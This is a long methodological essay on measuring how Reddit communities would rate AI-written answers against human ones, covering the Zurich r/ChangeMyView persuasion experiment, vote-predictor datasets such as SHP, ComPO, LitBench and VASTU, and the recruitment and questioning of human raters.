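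The Zurich delta rates can be converted into a win rate too. Take one model reply and one human reply, and say that a reply with a delta beats a reply without one. If both earn a delta or neither does, the comparison is a tie. With a delta rate of 0.17 for the Generic condition and 0.03 for humans, and treating the two outcomes as independent, the possibilities are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
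| Only the model's reply earns a delta | 0.17 × 0.97 = 0.165 |
| Only the human reply earns a delta | 0.83 × 0.03 = 0.025 |
| Both earn one | 0.17 × 0.03 = 0.005 |
| Neither earns one | 0.83 × 0.97 = 0.805 |

The model's win rate is 0.165 plus half of the 0.81 that are ties, or 0.57. More generally:

win rate = 0.5 + (model's delta rate − human delta rate) / 2

This formula holds even if outcomes are not independent, for example because some posters give deltas freely. The Personalization condition also comes to about 0.57 or 0.58, and Community Aligned to 0.53.

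A sixfold advantage in deltas becomes a modest win rate because most replies, whoever writes them, earn no delta. To reach a win rate of 0.85, a model would have to change the minds of 73% of posters. Changing the minds of 18% is already better than 99% of regular users manage, so no plausible model could get near a win rate of 0.85 on this measure.

Dropping the ties raises the model's win rate from 57% to 87%, even though the delta rates are the same. Exactly one reply earns a delta in 0.19 of the comparisons, and the model wins 0.165. The 87% happens to fall inside OpenAI's range, but it describes only a fifth of the comparisons, and a headline would probably leave out how ties were treated. OpenAI's definition raises a similar problem, because two replies graded on a five-point scale must often get the same grade, and it isn't clear from the cards how ties entered the percentile.

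Ratings can also capture differences that deltas miss. If two replies both fail to change the poster's mind but one is much better argued, a rater can give them a 2 and a 4. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that the persuasiveness of model and human replies follows bell curves with the same spread, and that posters award a delta whenever a reply passes a fixed threshold. Delta rates of 0.17 for the model and 0.03 for humans would then put the average model reply a little over 0.9 standard deviations above the average human one, and a random model reply would be more persuasive than a random human one about 75% of the time. Nobody has tested the bell curve assumption on this forum, but the estimate suggests that the disagreement between the studies may be smaller than the gap between 57% and 85%.

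Several other differences remain:

| | Zurich experiment | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The poster, who holds the view | Evaluators, who may not hold it |
| Human replies | All direct replies | Existing "persuasive" replies |
| Model's drafts | Best of 16, chosen by an LLM judge | No selection reported |
| Posts dropped | 583 of 1,061 | None reported |
| Does the judge know about the study? | No | Yes |

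The choice of judge is probably the most important of these. A poster reports whether their own mind changed, while OpenAI's evaluators graded how persuasive a reply seemed. A fluent, well-organised reply could easily earn a 4 from someone with no stake in the question and leave the poster unmoved. Neither study put the same replies before both kinds of judge, so the size of this effect is unknown. The Zurich experiment doesn't show that crowdworkers would have given a different answer, though the researchers had good reasons to distrust them.

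Both kinds of judge also differ from the community. A delta comes mainly from the poster, while dozens of members may vote on a reply. Those members may upvote a clever argument that fails to persuade, or ignore a plain one that answers the poster's particular worry.

OpenAI's human baseline is ambiguous. "Persuasive" replies may mean replies that won deltas, which would make the baseline far tougher than the Zurich one, but the definition of the percentile refers only to a random human reply. The live results make the tougher baseline hard to believe, at least if evaluators judge as posters do. On the bell-curve assumption above, a model that beat 85% of delta-winning replies would earn deltas on about nine posts in ten. GPT-4o scored in OpenAI's top range and also wrote some of the replies in the Zurich experiment, where the best condition earned deltas on fewer than two posts in ten. Either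 the baseline included weaker replies, or the evaluators were much easier to impress than the posters, or both.

Picking the best of 16 drafts should favour the Zurich models, provided that the LLM judge chose sensibly. Anyone who wants to know how users would receive a model's ordinary answers should test those answers, because results from selected drafts also depend on the judge. The invented identities may have helped the Zurich models too. The paid evaluators' awareness of the study could affect their ratings in either direction, since they may read more carefully than a busy poster does or give generous grades to anything that looks thorough.

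The models in both studies are about two years old, and current ones would probably do better on either test. Repeating the Zurich experiment to find out would break the forum's rules again, and would now also break Reddit's requirement to label automated accounts.

### Why the model trained on winning replies did worst

The Zurich researchers trained a model on r/ChangeMyView replies that had already won deltas. It earned deltas about half as often as untuned models that had seen only the post, though it still beat the human baseline by a wide margin. The researchers did not establish why it did worse than the untuned models.

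With about 159 posts in each condition, the Generic replies received roughly 27 deltas and the Community Aligned ones 14. If the two conditions were equally persuasive, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time, so chance can't be ruled out.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The Generic replies came from three models, while the Community Aligned replies came only from GPT-4o. If Claude or Llama wrote better arguments than GPT-4o, or if more varied drafts gave the tournament a better winner, the Generic condition could have won even if fine-tuning did no harm.

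The remaining explanations are conjecture. The most plausible is that the fine-tuning taught the model to write like people who were, on average, less persuasive than it already was. Only about 3% of human comments win deltas, and some of those presumably won because the poster was already wavering. A model that imitates the winning comments learns their tone, length and habits along with whatever made them work. The fine-tuning data also contains no losing comments, so it doesn't show which features win deltas and which are merely typical of the forum.

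The LLM judge may also have contributed. Language models often favor certain kinds of writing, and a judge that is decent at ranking polished drafts may be worse at ranking drafts that sound like Reddit. If so, the tournament would have improved the Community Aligned replies less than the others.

If the imitation explanation is right, we should be wary of judging a model's answers by how closely they resemble a community's past favourites. The models that wrote the Generic replies were not trained on the forum's style, yet posters gave those replies more deltas than the fine-tuned ones. A fourth condition, in which ordinary GPT-4o wrote all 16 drafts, would have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of using three models.

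## Predicting votes from votes already cast

The Zurich researchers used past winning replies from r/ChangeMyView to train a model that writes replies. A vote predictor is trained on the same kind of history but scores replies instead of writing them. Once trained, it can score 500 answers in minutes at almost no cost.

An evaluator who wants to train a vote predictor on Reddit data needs Reddit's permission. They must also turn the archive into examples that show what members liked rather than what they happened to see, which is harder.

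### Turning an archive into preference pairs

An archive holds each thread's question and comments, along with each comment's score and posting time. Most vote predictors learn from pairs of comments in the same thread, which removes differences in audience size between threads. But early comments have longer to collect votes, so always labeling the higher-scoring comment as the better one would mislabel some pairs.

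In 2023 Stanford researchers released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which handles this by keeping a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. It contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, including r/askculinary, r/legaladvice and r/changemyview. The researchers built it with techniques from Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta's *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), a paper on measuring how hard a dataset is for a given model.

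Suppose one comment appears at 10 a.m. and finishes with 40 points, and another appears at noon and finishes with 90. The noon comment scored higher even though the earlier one had two more hours to collect votes, so SHP records a preference for the noon comment. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the earlier comment might be better or might only be older.

One list in the dataset's documentation gives the time order backwards, which could mislead anyone who reimplements the rule. The introduction and the data fields give the correct order.

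*ComPO*'s researchers later used the same rule with more filters. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

1. Choose threads in which the post asks a question, and collect the comments that reply to it directly.
2. Drop comments that somebody has deleted or edited, that moderators wrote or pinned, or that came from the original poster.
3. Pair the remaining comments within each thread, and keep a pair only if the later comment has the higher score.
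4. Drop pairs in which the scores are too close or the lengths too different.
5. Keep at most five pairs from each thread.
6. Set aside some whole threads for testing.

The limit in step 5 keeps a few huge threads from dominating the training, since a thread with just 50 comments contains 1,225 possible pairs. Step 6 sets aside threads rather than pairs because the same comment can appear in many pairs, and a predictor tested on comments it had already seen would look better than it is.

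### What the time rule leaves behind

The rule discards every pair in which the higher-scored comment was posted first. This removes a lot of data, but large subreddits still have enough pairs left. Less obviously, the higher-scored comment in every remaining pair is also the newer one, so a predictor may learn to favour whatever is typical of late comments. Length is probably one such trait, since long comments take longer to write.

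*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. It applied the rule to stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write fiction in response to a prompt. The winning story was the longer one in 65% of the pairs. Readers may prefer longer stories, or the rule may have helped produce the pattern. The figure alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

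The rule also doesn't remove herding. If the noon comment happened to get a few upvotes in its first minutes, it may have risen up the page and gained the rest because more people saw it. Stanford's documentation notes that, because Reddit shows scores publicly, the labels may differ from what members would choose if they voted independently.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already dealt with timing differently in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They trained DialogRPT, a family of models that predict votes and replies, on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012. They paired only comments posted within an hour of each other, whichever came first. This keeps some pairs in which the earlier comment won, but it still leaves that comment with up to an extra hour to collect votes. Neither version of the 10 a.m. and noon example would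 produce a pair, because the comments are two hours apart.

### Ratio, length and deletion filters

SHP accepts a pair even if the winner leads by a single point, though it suggests training only on pairs with a wide gap. *ComPO* requires the winner to have at least twice the loser's score, so a comment with 90 points can be paired with one that has 40, but not with one that has 60. *LitBench* requires only that the lead be at least 25% of the winner's score, so it would keep both pairs.

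These ratio filters remove many of the pairs that a few chance votes decided. On r/askculinary, the Stanford researchers trained a predictor only on pairs with at least a twofold gap, using no more than five from each post. It did better on most test pairs than one trained on everything, including pairs with narrower gaps. A ratio filter doesn't remove herding, though, because herding can produce wide gaps. It is also weak at low scores, where 4 points against 2 counts as a twofold gap. SHP therefore also sets a minimum score of 2, and *LitBench* sets one of 10.

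Another option is to keep the close pairs but trust them less. *VPO* (2024) uses the two scores to set a target probability for each pair, instead of just marking one answer as better. In the simplest version, the target would be the winner's share of the points. A 90 to 40 result would give a target of about 69%, and a 90 to 85 result would give about 51%.

Length filters can be mild or strong. *ComPO* drops a pair if one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other, which removes one-line jokes matched against essays but allows a general preference for longer text. Fein and colleagues discarded pairs until the winner was shorter as often as it was longer. A predictor trained on such data can't succeed by picking the longer text, but if a community really likes long answers, the predictor won't learn that preference. This matters when the model being evaluated writes twice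 as much as the forum's members.

Deletion filters remove comments with missing text and comments that changed after people voted on them. Dropping moderators' comments and pinned comments removes those that drew votes because of who wrote them or where they appeared. The remaining sample is biased, because people delete comments that go down badly and moderators remove those that break the rules. SHP's minimum score then excludes most of the disliked comments that are left. A predictor trained on this data learns to tell good comments from fairly good ones, but its training data includes few that members reject outright. DialogRPT's training data is better in this respect, since it includes heavily downvoted comments as losing examples.

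To measure how much the filters help, Fein and colleagues also trained the same small model on different versions of the r/WritingPrompts archive. Without the time rule, the model reached 65% accuracy on their test pairs, despite having about nine times as many training pairs as the filtered version. With the time rule but no length balancing, it reached 70% and usually preferred the longer story. The model trained on fully filtered data did better than both, but it had an advantage because the test pairs had passed through the same filters. The experiment shows that the filters change what a predictor learns, but not that they bring its predictions closer to what members would say if asked.

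### Training a predictor and reading its output

The usual method starts with an existing language model and replaces its last layer, which normally chooses the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the question with each comment in a pair separately and gives each comment a quality score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, so that winners tend to score higher than losers. The Stanford researchers advise against going through the data many times, because the model soon starts to memorise comments that appear in several pairs.

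The evaluator uses the predictor to score the model's answer and the human answer to each of the 500 questions, then converts the score differences into an estimated win rate.

The training labels record which comment finished with more points, so this method predicts the collective result of many votes, whereas the win rate defined at the start concerned a single member's preference. Suppose 60% of members prefer answer A to answer B, and 101 members vote for one or the other. A will win about 98% of the time, so an ideal predictor trained on such outcomes would give A a 98% chance. The evaluator should therefore describe the result as the share of questions on which the model's answer would outscore the human one. That figure may be more useful than the original win rate, but it can be much further from 50% than the share of members who prefer the model.

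### Accuracy within a thread

*ComPO*'s dataset has almost 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, which the researchers chose because communities with similar topics often disagree. They trained one set of predictors with the subreddit's name as input and another without it. Both used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

| Subject of the subreddits | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
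|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so these predictors are informative but weak. Naming the subreddit added at most about one percentage point, which is surprising if communities differ as much as the earlier evidence suggests. This is probably partly because the question often reveals the subreddit. It may also be because many differences between replies, such as whether they answer the question, matter to every community.

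The subreddit's name made more difference when *ComPO* trained models to write answers. *ComPO* compared answers written for the right subreddit with answers written for a random one on a similar subject, using GPT-4 to guess which would get more upvotes. The answers for the wrong subreddit won 41% to 48% of the comparisons.

They also asked people to guess which of two model-written answers a subreddit would upvote more, a method worth copying with some caution. One answer came from a model trained with subreddit names and the other from a model trained without them. They could not recruit enough members of the subreddits, so they found Reddit users who resembled those members, such as women for r/AskWomen. Of these annotators, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally. The others first spent five to ten minutes browsing it and looking at what got upvotes.

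Annotators chose the answer from the model trained with names 46.5% of the time and the other answer 37.1% of the time, a win rate of about 55%. Agreement among annotators was moderate, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority choice matched GPT-4's about 70% of the time.

Asking outsiders to guess a community's votes is sensible because it stops them from reporting their own taste instead. But the researchers had no real votes on these answers, so they could not check the guesses. The agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that the guesses were right, since people and GPT-4 may misjudge r/Conservative in the same way.

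Other predictors have done better on their own test sets. A model trained on all of SHP chose the right comment 72% to 73% of the time, with individual subreddits ranging from 65% to 80%. SHP draws on subreddits that value helpful answers with some objective basis, and votes there are probably easier to predict than votes on political arguments. SHP's creators also warn that a predictor trained on one subreddit does badly on an unrelated one, such as when it is trained on cooking questions and tested on questions about cars.

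Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, trained a separate predictor for each of 13 subreddits, starting from DialogRPT. Their best version, which read the comment, the post's title and the time of posting, averaged 73.9% accuracy. Adding the title and time improved accuracy significantly, so some of that accuracy comes from knowing when a comment appeared, which has little to do with how much people liked it. An evaluator who uses such a predictor should give the model's answer and the human answer the same posting time. Otherwise the comparison will partly measure the difference in assigned times.

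These percentages don't rank the methods, because each dataset is filtered differently and pairs with a wider score gap are easier to predict. They do give some idea of how prediction errors affect a win rate. Suppose the model's answer would outscore the human one on 70% of questions, and the predictor picks the right winner 65% of the time, whichever answer that is. If the evaluator counts the predictor's picks, the model appears to win 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35, or 56%. Errors like these, which are equally likely whichever answer wins, shrink a lead without reversing it, but errors that favour one kind of author could reverse it.

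### Recognising valued comments across threads

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a slightly different skill. The researchers collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits covering games, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. They called a comment valued if its score was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit, and not valued if it was below the 70th. They excluded comments in between and took equal numbers from the two groups.

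The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen unvalued one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, trained once on all 15 | 0.73 |
| Two small language models, fine-tuned and shown the parent comment | 0.70 and 0.71 |
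| Simple statistical model (logistic regression), one for each subreddit | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the subreddit's description and the parent comment | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, with no further training | 0.59 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. It is very small by current standards and runs on one graphics card. Training on the community's own votes mattered more than size, since even logistic regression beat GPT-4o. DialogRPT's low score also suggests that learning what Reddit users like in general isn't enough, although its training data was several years older than the comments it scored.

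An AUROC of 0.74 may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks. The two comments in a *VASTU* comparison usually come from different threads, and the selection did not control for timing. An excellent reply in a thread that nobody read counts as unvalued, and a model cannot tell this from the text. The result also depends on the cutoff for valued comments. ModernBERT's AUROC rose to 0.79 when Goyal and colleagues raised the cutoff to the 99th percentile, and fell to 0.70 when they lowered it to the 90th.

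*VASTU* reports that models given a plain prompt missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often treated short or witty comments as low effort, penalised harmless swearing, and failed to recognise a community's in-jokes.

The 80% miss rate is still somewhat misleading, because it partly reflects the threshold the models used for saying yes. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of the community's upvotes, but half of the test comments were, so a model that took the question literally would say no to almost everything. Consistent with this, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or supplied a list of human values lowered the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points but hardly changed the AUROC.

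The AUROC comparison is fairer, but it also puts the prompted models at a disadvantage because they answered only yes or no. Comments with the same answer are tied, so the AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments the model accepts and the share of unvalued ones it rejects. A model that accepts 20% of the valued comments and rejects 96% of the others gets 0.58. It might well do better if it rated each comment out of 100. But the fine-tuned small language models also gave only labels and still beat GPT-4o, so the advantage of training on local votes is probably real.

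It is less clear how far the result applies today. The prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and community tastes have changed since then. An evaluator could train ModernBERT on *VASTU* in an afternoon, but the trained model would predict what r/legaladvice liked almost ten years ago.

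### LitBench and its check on new readers

The test pairs in *LitBench* are more recent. Fein and colleagues used 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing. Their best predictor, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. The gap is much smaller than in *VASTU*, perhaps because the model was given both stories together and only had to pick the better one. *EnGRICH* (2026) used the same test set and ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first story.

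When Fein and colleagues trained a version of the predictor to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, accuracy fell to 72%. The prompted models in *VASTU* also did not consistently benefit from reasoning step by step. Models may learn what a community likes more easily from thousands of examples than by reasoning from principles.

The researchers also tested their predictor on new stories and new readers. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the predictor to pick the best and worst. Forty-six people recruited online in the United States and Britain compared these stories in pairs, with 10 to 13 readers for each pair. Readers preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

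This is a success, since neither the stories nor the readers came from Reddit, but a modest one. The win rate was only about 58%, even though the predictor was choosing the extremes of 64 stories, which should have produced the widest gap it could find. Two stories picked at random would presumably differ less.

The 78% and 58% accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the first compares the predictor with a collective result and the second with individual readers, who often disagree with one another. If 58% of readers prefer a story, a large enough vote would nearly always put it ahead. Some of the drop may also come from the readers, who weren't members of r/WritingPrompts, or from the stories, which may have been too alike for anyone to have strong preferences. The experiment changed the readers and the stories' authors at the same time, so it doesn't show how much either change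 mattered.

### From human comments to model answers

The main weakness of vote predictors is that they learn from comments written by people, but evaluators apply them to answers written by models. A predictor trained on SHP, where every comment comes from a person, learns which features distinguish popular human comments from less popular ones. Those features may mean something else in a model's answer. For example, tidy paragraphs and correct spelling may show that a human writer took care, but nearly every language model answer has both. The predictor might score all of them higher for it, although members may find the same tidy paragraphs tiresome when they see them in every generated answer.

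Gao and colleagues recognised the problem in 2020. Their vote model had seen only human comments, so they treated its output as conditional on the reply looking human and multiplied it by a second estimate:

P(preferred and human-like) = P(preferred, given human-like) × P(human-like)

A separate classifier, trained to tell human replies from random or machine-written ones, supplied the last term. This made sense when machine replies were often incoherent. It works less well now, because the classifier would mostly be detecting a style. If members can't recognise that style or don't mind it, that term lowers the model's estimated rating even though members wouldn't mark its replies down for their style.

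*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models on sets of stories written for the same premise. The models were much worse at picking the preferred story when a person had written it and language models had written the alternatives, because they tended to favour the machine-written stories. Most were trained on general comparisons and not on a forum's votes, so the result may not carry over to a predictor like *LitBench*'s. But it shows that a model can do reasonably well at comparing machine-written stories with each other and still be wrong when comparing them with human ones.

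The obvious remedy is to add model-written text to the training data, but Xia and colleagues got poor results when they trained directly on human stories against machine-written ones. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two. The model could presumably succeed by recognising whether a human or a machine had written a story, without learning what made it good. They instead had two language models continue the same story, showed only one of them the human author's continuation, and labelled that model's version as better. This assumes that seeing the human continuation leads to a better one, which they checked on just 20 pairs. An evaluator who wants to predict votes has a further difficulty, because few communities have knowingly voted on model-written answers.

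In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators told human text from machine text with 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets. The two kinds of text differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. The annotators did not always prefer the human text, especially when they could not tell who had written it. A predictor that added a fixed bonus or penalty for machine text would therefore be wrong in many cases.

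The error can run in the other direction on advice forums. Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" were among the best signs of a valued comment in *VASTU*'s three advice subreddits taken together, but counted against a comment in the science subreddits. Model-written advice may contain far fewer of these words. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, collected 30,000 responses from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises Reddit threads, and found that first-person language declined sharply when the tool turned members' comments into an answer. There is less reason to use "I" in a summary than in a direct reply, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary chatbots.

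A predictor trained on advice forums could mark down a model's answers for lacking personal experience. This might be correct if members upvote comments because the writer has been through the same thing. It might be too harsh if "I" just tends to appear in comments that are specific and warm, since a model's answer can have those qualities without using "I". The predictor could also score a model's answer about an invented divorce as highly as a person's answer about a real one.

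A recent archive reflects current tastes, but people will have used language models to write some of its comments. A predictor trained on comments from 2025 is therefore trained partly on machine-written text, and nobody knows which comments those are. The archive also leaves out whatever moderators caught and removed. Training on comments from 2016 avoids the machine-written text, since those comments are certainly human, but they reflect old tastes.

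None of these studies compares a predictor's verdicts with a community's votes on human and model answers to the same questions. Until somebody does, vote predictors are probably safer for comparing two models than for comparing a model with people. If a predictor overrates everything models write by roughly the same amount, the error cancels when both answers come from models. The check on new readers in *LitBench* was a comparison of this kind. The error won't cancel completely if one model's style is further from human writing than the other's.

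An evaluator can at least measure how much style affects a predictor's scores. Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite Reddit comments, changing one quality such as formality while keeping the content, and compared the predicted scores before and after. They list the use of synthetic comments as a limitation. Annotators familiar with the topics judged 91% of the original comments suitable for the subreddit but only 71% of the rewritten ones, so the rewriting did some damage that the predicted scores may not reflect.

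The same technique can serve as a test. The evaluator asks a model to rewrite the forum's human answers in its own style without adding or removing any advice, then scores both versions. If the rewritten answers gained 0.8 on the predictor's scale and the model's own answers led the originals by 1.0, most of that lead would be due to style. The evaluator would then have to find out from people whether the forum's members like the style as much as the predictor's scores suggest.

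## Recruiting people to rate the answers

Vote predictors learn from human comments, so they may misjudge a model's prose. Recruited raters judge that prose directly, but they are usually paid, and they read answers that a forum member might scroll past. How well their ratings match the community's votes depends on choices the evaluator makes before collecting ratings.

### Members, crowdworkers or experts

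Members of the target community are the best raters, since the win rate is meant to measure their preferences. They are hard to find, so *ComPO* used similar people instead. If moderators won't help, the evaluator can look for members on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. If 2% of its workers read the forum, finding 100 readers takes about 5,000 half-minute screening surveys, which cost about $830 at $20 an hour. The evaluator should ask about a long list of forums, including one that doesn't exist, because workers have an incentive to claim they read whichever forum gets them into a paid study.

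A screening survey also shows who answers carefully. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend inviting only those people to the main study.

Crowdworkers who have never visited the forum are cheaper and quicker to recruit, but their tastes may differ from the members'. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. The models' ranking changed a lot depending on who rated them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. The subject also affected the ranking. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where people could talk about anything. An evaluator should therefore use the forum's own questions,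 even with outside raters.

In a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Ranks exaggerate these differences because many lower-ranked models had nearly the same score, so a small change could move them several places. Still, age is easy to match, so an evaluator who can't reach the community's members should at least recruit people of about the same age.

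Matching raters to the community by age won't always help. *HumT DumT* (2025) used the PRISM data to study how human-like people want a model to sound, and found no significant differences by age, gender or race. But *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that people under 45 gave lower ratings than older people to responses containing personal stories. That could matter on an advice forum, where members often upvote personal experience. Forum members also share interests and in-jokes that demographic questions don't capture.

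Experts are useful when lay readers can't tell whether an answer is right. The best-known example comes from r/AskDocs, a subreddit where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer health questions. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that a physician had answered in October 2022 and put each one to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They removed phrases that revealed which reply was the chatbot's and showed each pair of replies, in random order, to three health professionals from a panel of five. These raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

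The study is good evidence that these clinicians preferred the chatbot's replies to those other doctors had written for free on Reddit. It is weaker evidence about clinicians in general, because there were only five and all were co-authors, though they didn't know who had written each reply. The clinicians didn't separately check the replies for accuracy. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask patients, who may judge empathy differently. The researchers also didn't compare the clinicians' verdicts with Reddit scores, so the study doesn't show which replies the forum's members would have upvoted.

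*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) partly filled this gap by asking 1,454 online participants to imagine that they were the patient in 65 of the same questions. Like the clinicians, these lay readers rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic than the physicians', at 3.25 out of 5 against 2.60. But imagining a lump or a head injury is different from having one, and these participants weren't r/AskDocs members.

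Experts are also scarce. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* recruited 43 licensed mental health clinicians, who together judged 104 pairs of answers, fewer than planned. Recruiting experts to estimate votes is probably worthwhile only if the forum's voters are experts too.

### What to ask, and on what scale

The evaluator should ask members for their own preference, with a question worded close to the act it is meant to predict, such as "Which of these would you be more likely to upvote?" Outsiders can give their own preference or guess the community's. A guess makes more sense if they have spent time reading the forum, but they may fall back on a stereotype of its members. If the budget allows, the evaluator can ask half of the outsiders for their own preference and the other half for a guess. A large gap between the two results would be a warning that outsiders' own preferences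 are a poor guide to the community's, though it wouldn't show that the guesses are right.

The wording of the question can change the result considerably. Petrova and colleagues asked participants to choose an overall winner and also to compare the models on four narrower qualities. Participants chose a tie in 10% of the overall comparisons, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Grok-3 ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. A high rating on one quality may not predict what people choose, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* suggests. An evaluator who asks only about empathy or helpfulness therefore has to guess how those ratings relate to upvotes.

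Asking members what they value in a reply can't replace showing them replies. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants said what mattered to them before they talked to any model. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

The evaluator can then collect pairwise choices, which give the win rate directly, or ratings on a scale. PRISM used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that raters didn't see. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how strongly people preferred a reply, and they point out that ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. Ratings are noisier than choices, though, because rating is harder and two people who like a reply equally may score it 70 and 85. Coarse scales also produce many ties, as OpenAI's five-point persuasion test did.

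For most evaluators the best format is probably a pairwise choice with a "no difference" option, followed by a slider for each answer. The choice gives the win rate, and the sliders show whether the winner was good or merely less bad. Each answer should appear first in half of the comparisons. Showing the answers side by side makes differences in length and formatting more obvious than they are to somebody scrolling through a thread. Ruben and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant just one reply, but that takes far more people.

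### The human answers, and how long they are

The evaluator has already defined a typical human answer, and the simplest way to apply that definition is to pick one eligible comment at random from each thread.

Studies of medical and psychological advice suggest that the choice of human baseline may matter a lot. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Reddit replies tagged as written by physicians got significantly more negative ratings than answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every quality except the use of references. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, the AI scored 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality and experts writing for a newspaper advice column scored 3.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, ChatGPT did worse than physicians giving real-world advice on medicines.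 The studies used different models and raters, so the baseline can't explain all of the differences, but the results are consistent with models doing best against hasty human replies.

Differences in length also make the ratings hard to interpret. The physicians' replies on r/AskDocs averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. When Ayers and colleagues kept only physician replies longer than the median, the preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and when they kept only the longest quarter, it fell to 62.0%. Raters may like long answers, or doctors who write more may also write better. Ruben and colleagues' coders found the physicians' replies much more hurried and less structured than the chatbot's, which probably affected the ratings too.

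PRISM asked its models to keep replies to 50 words to reduce the effect of length, but longer replies still got higher ratings, as did replies that ended in a question or used numbered points. Together with a few other features, such as refusals, these explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. An evaluator who wants to know how members would receive a model's ordinary answers shouldn't cap their length. But a paid rater reads all of a 400-word answer and may reward the effort, while a forum member may stop after two lines. A second test with capped answers, on perhaps 100 questions, would show how much of the model's lead depends on length.

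Fluently written details can also mislead raters. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) warns that a model can make a post seem more credible by adding unverified content, because readers can't tell where the additions came from. Crowdworkers might rate an answer highly because it cites an invented statute, while knowledgeable forum members might notice that the statute doesn't exist.

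### What raters know about the author

The penalty for labelling an answer as machine-written varies. The largest study, Raj, Berg and Seamans' *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. In a typical experiment, all participants read creative writing by ChatGPT, and the researchers told a random half that a person had written it. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, puts the average penalty for the AI label at 6.2%.

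The results varied between experiments. The researchers' *Online Appendix* reports that in one experiment, with 2,755 people, the AI label lowered enjoyment but made no significant difference to rated quality or creativity. In the next, with 2,753 people and prose from a newer model, the label lowered all three. In another, it lowered enjoyment and creativity ratings less for stories about aliens than for stories about people.

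*Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect of labels on short fiction. Readers gave average ratings of 4.72 to stories labelled human, 4.52 to the same stories labelled AI and 4.37 to unlabelled ones. But with only about 250 readers across the three groups, the study couldn't rule out the usual penalty of 6.2%. On a rating of 4.72, that is about 0.29 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and detecting it reliably takes nearly 400 readers in each group. If ratings follow bell curves, a penalty of that size would lead readers to rate a text labelled human above an identical text labelled AI about 56% of the time. So a label could reverse the result of a close comparison but wouldn't undo a large lead.

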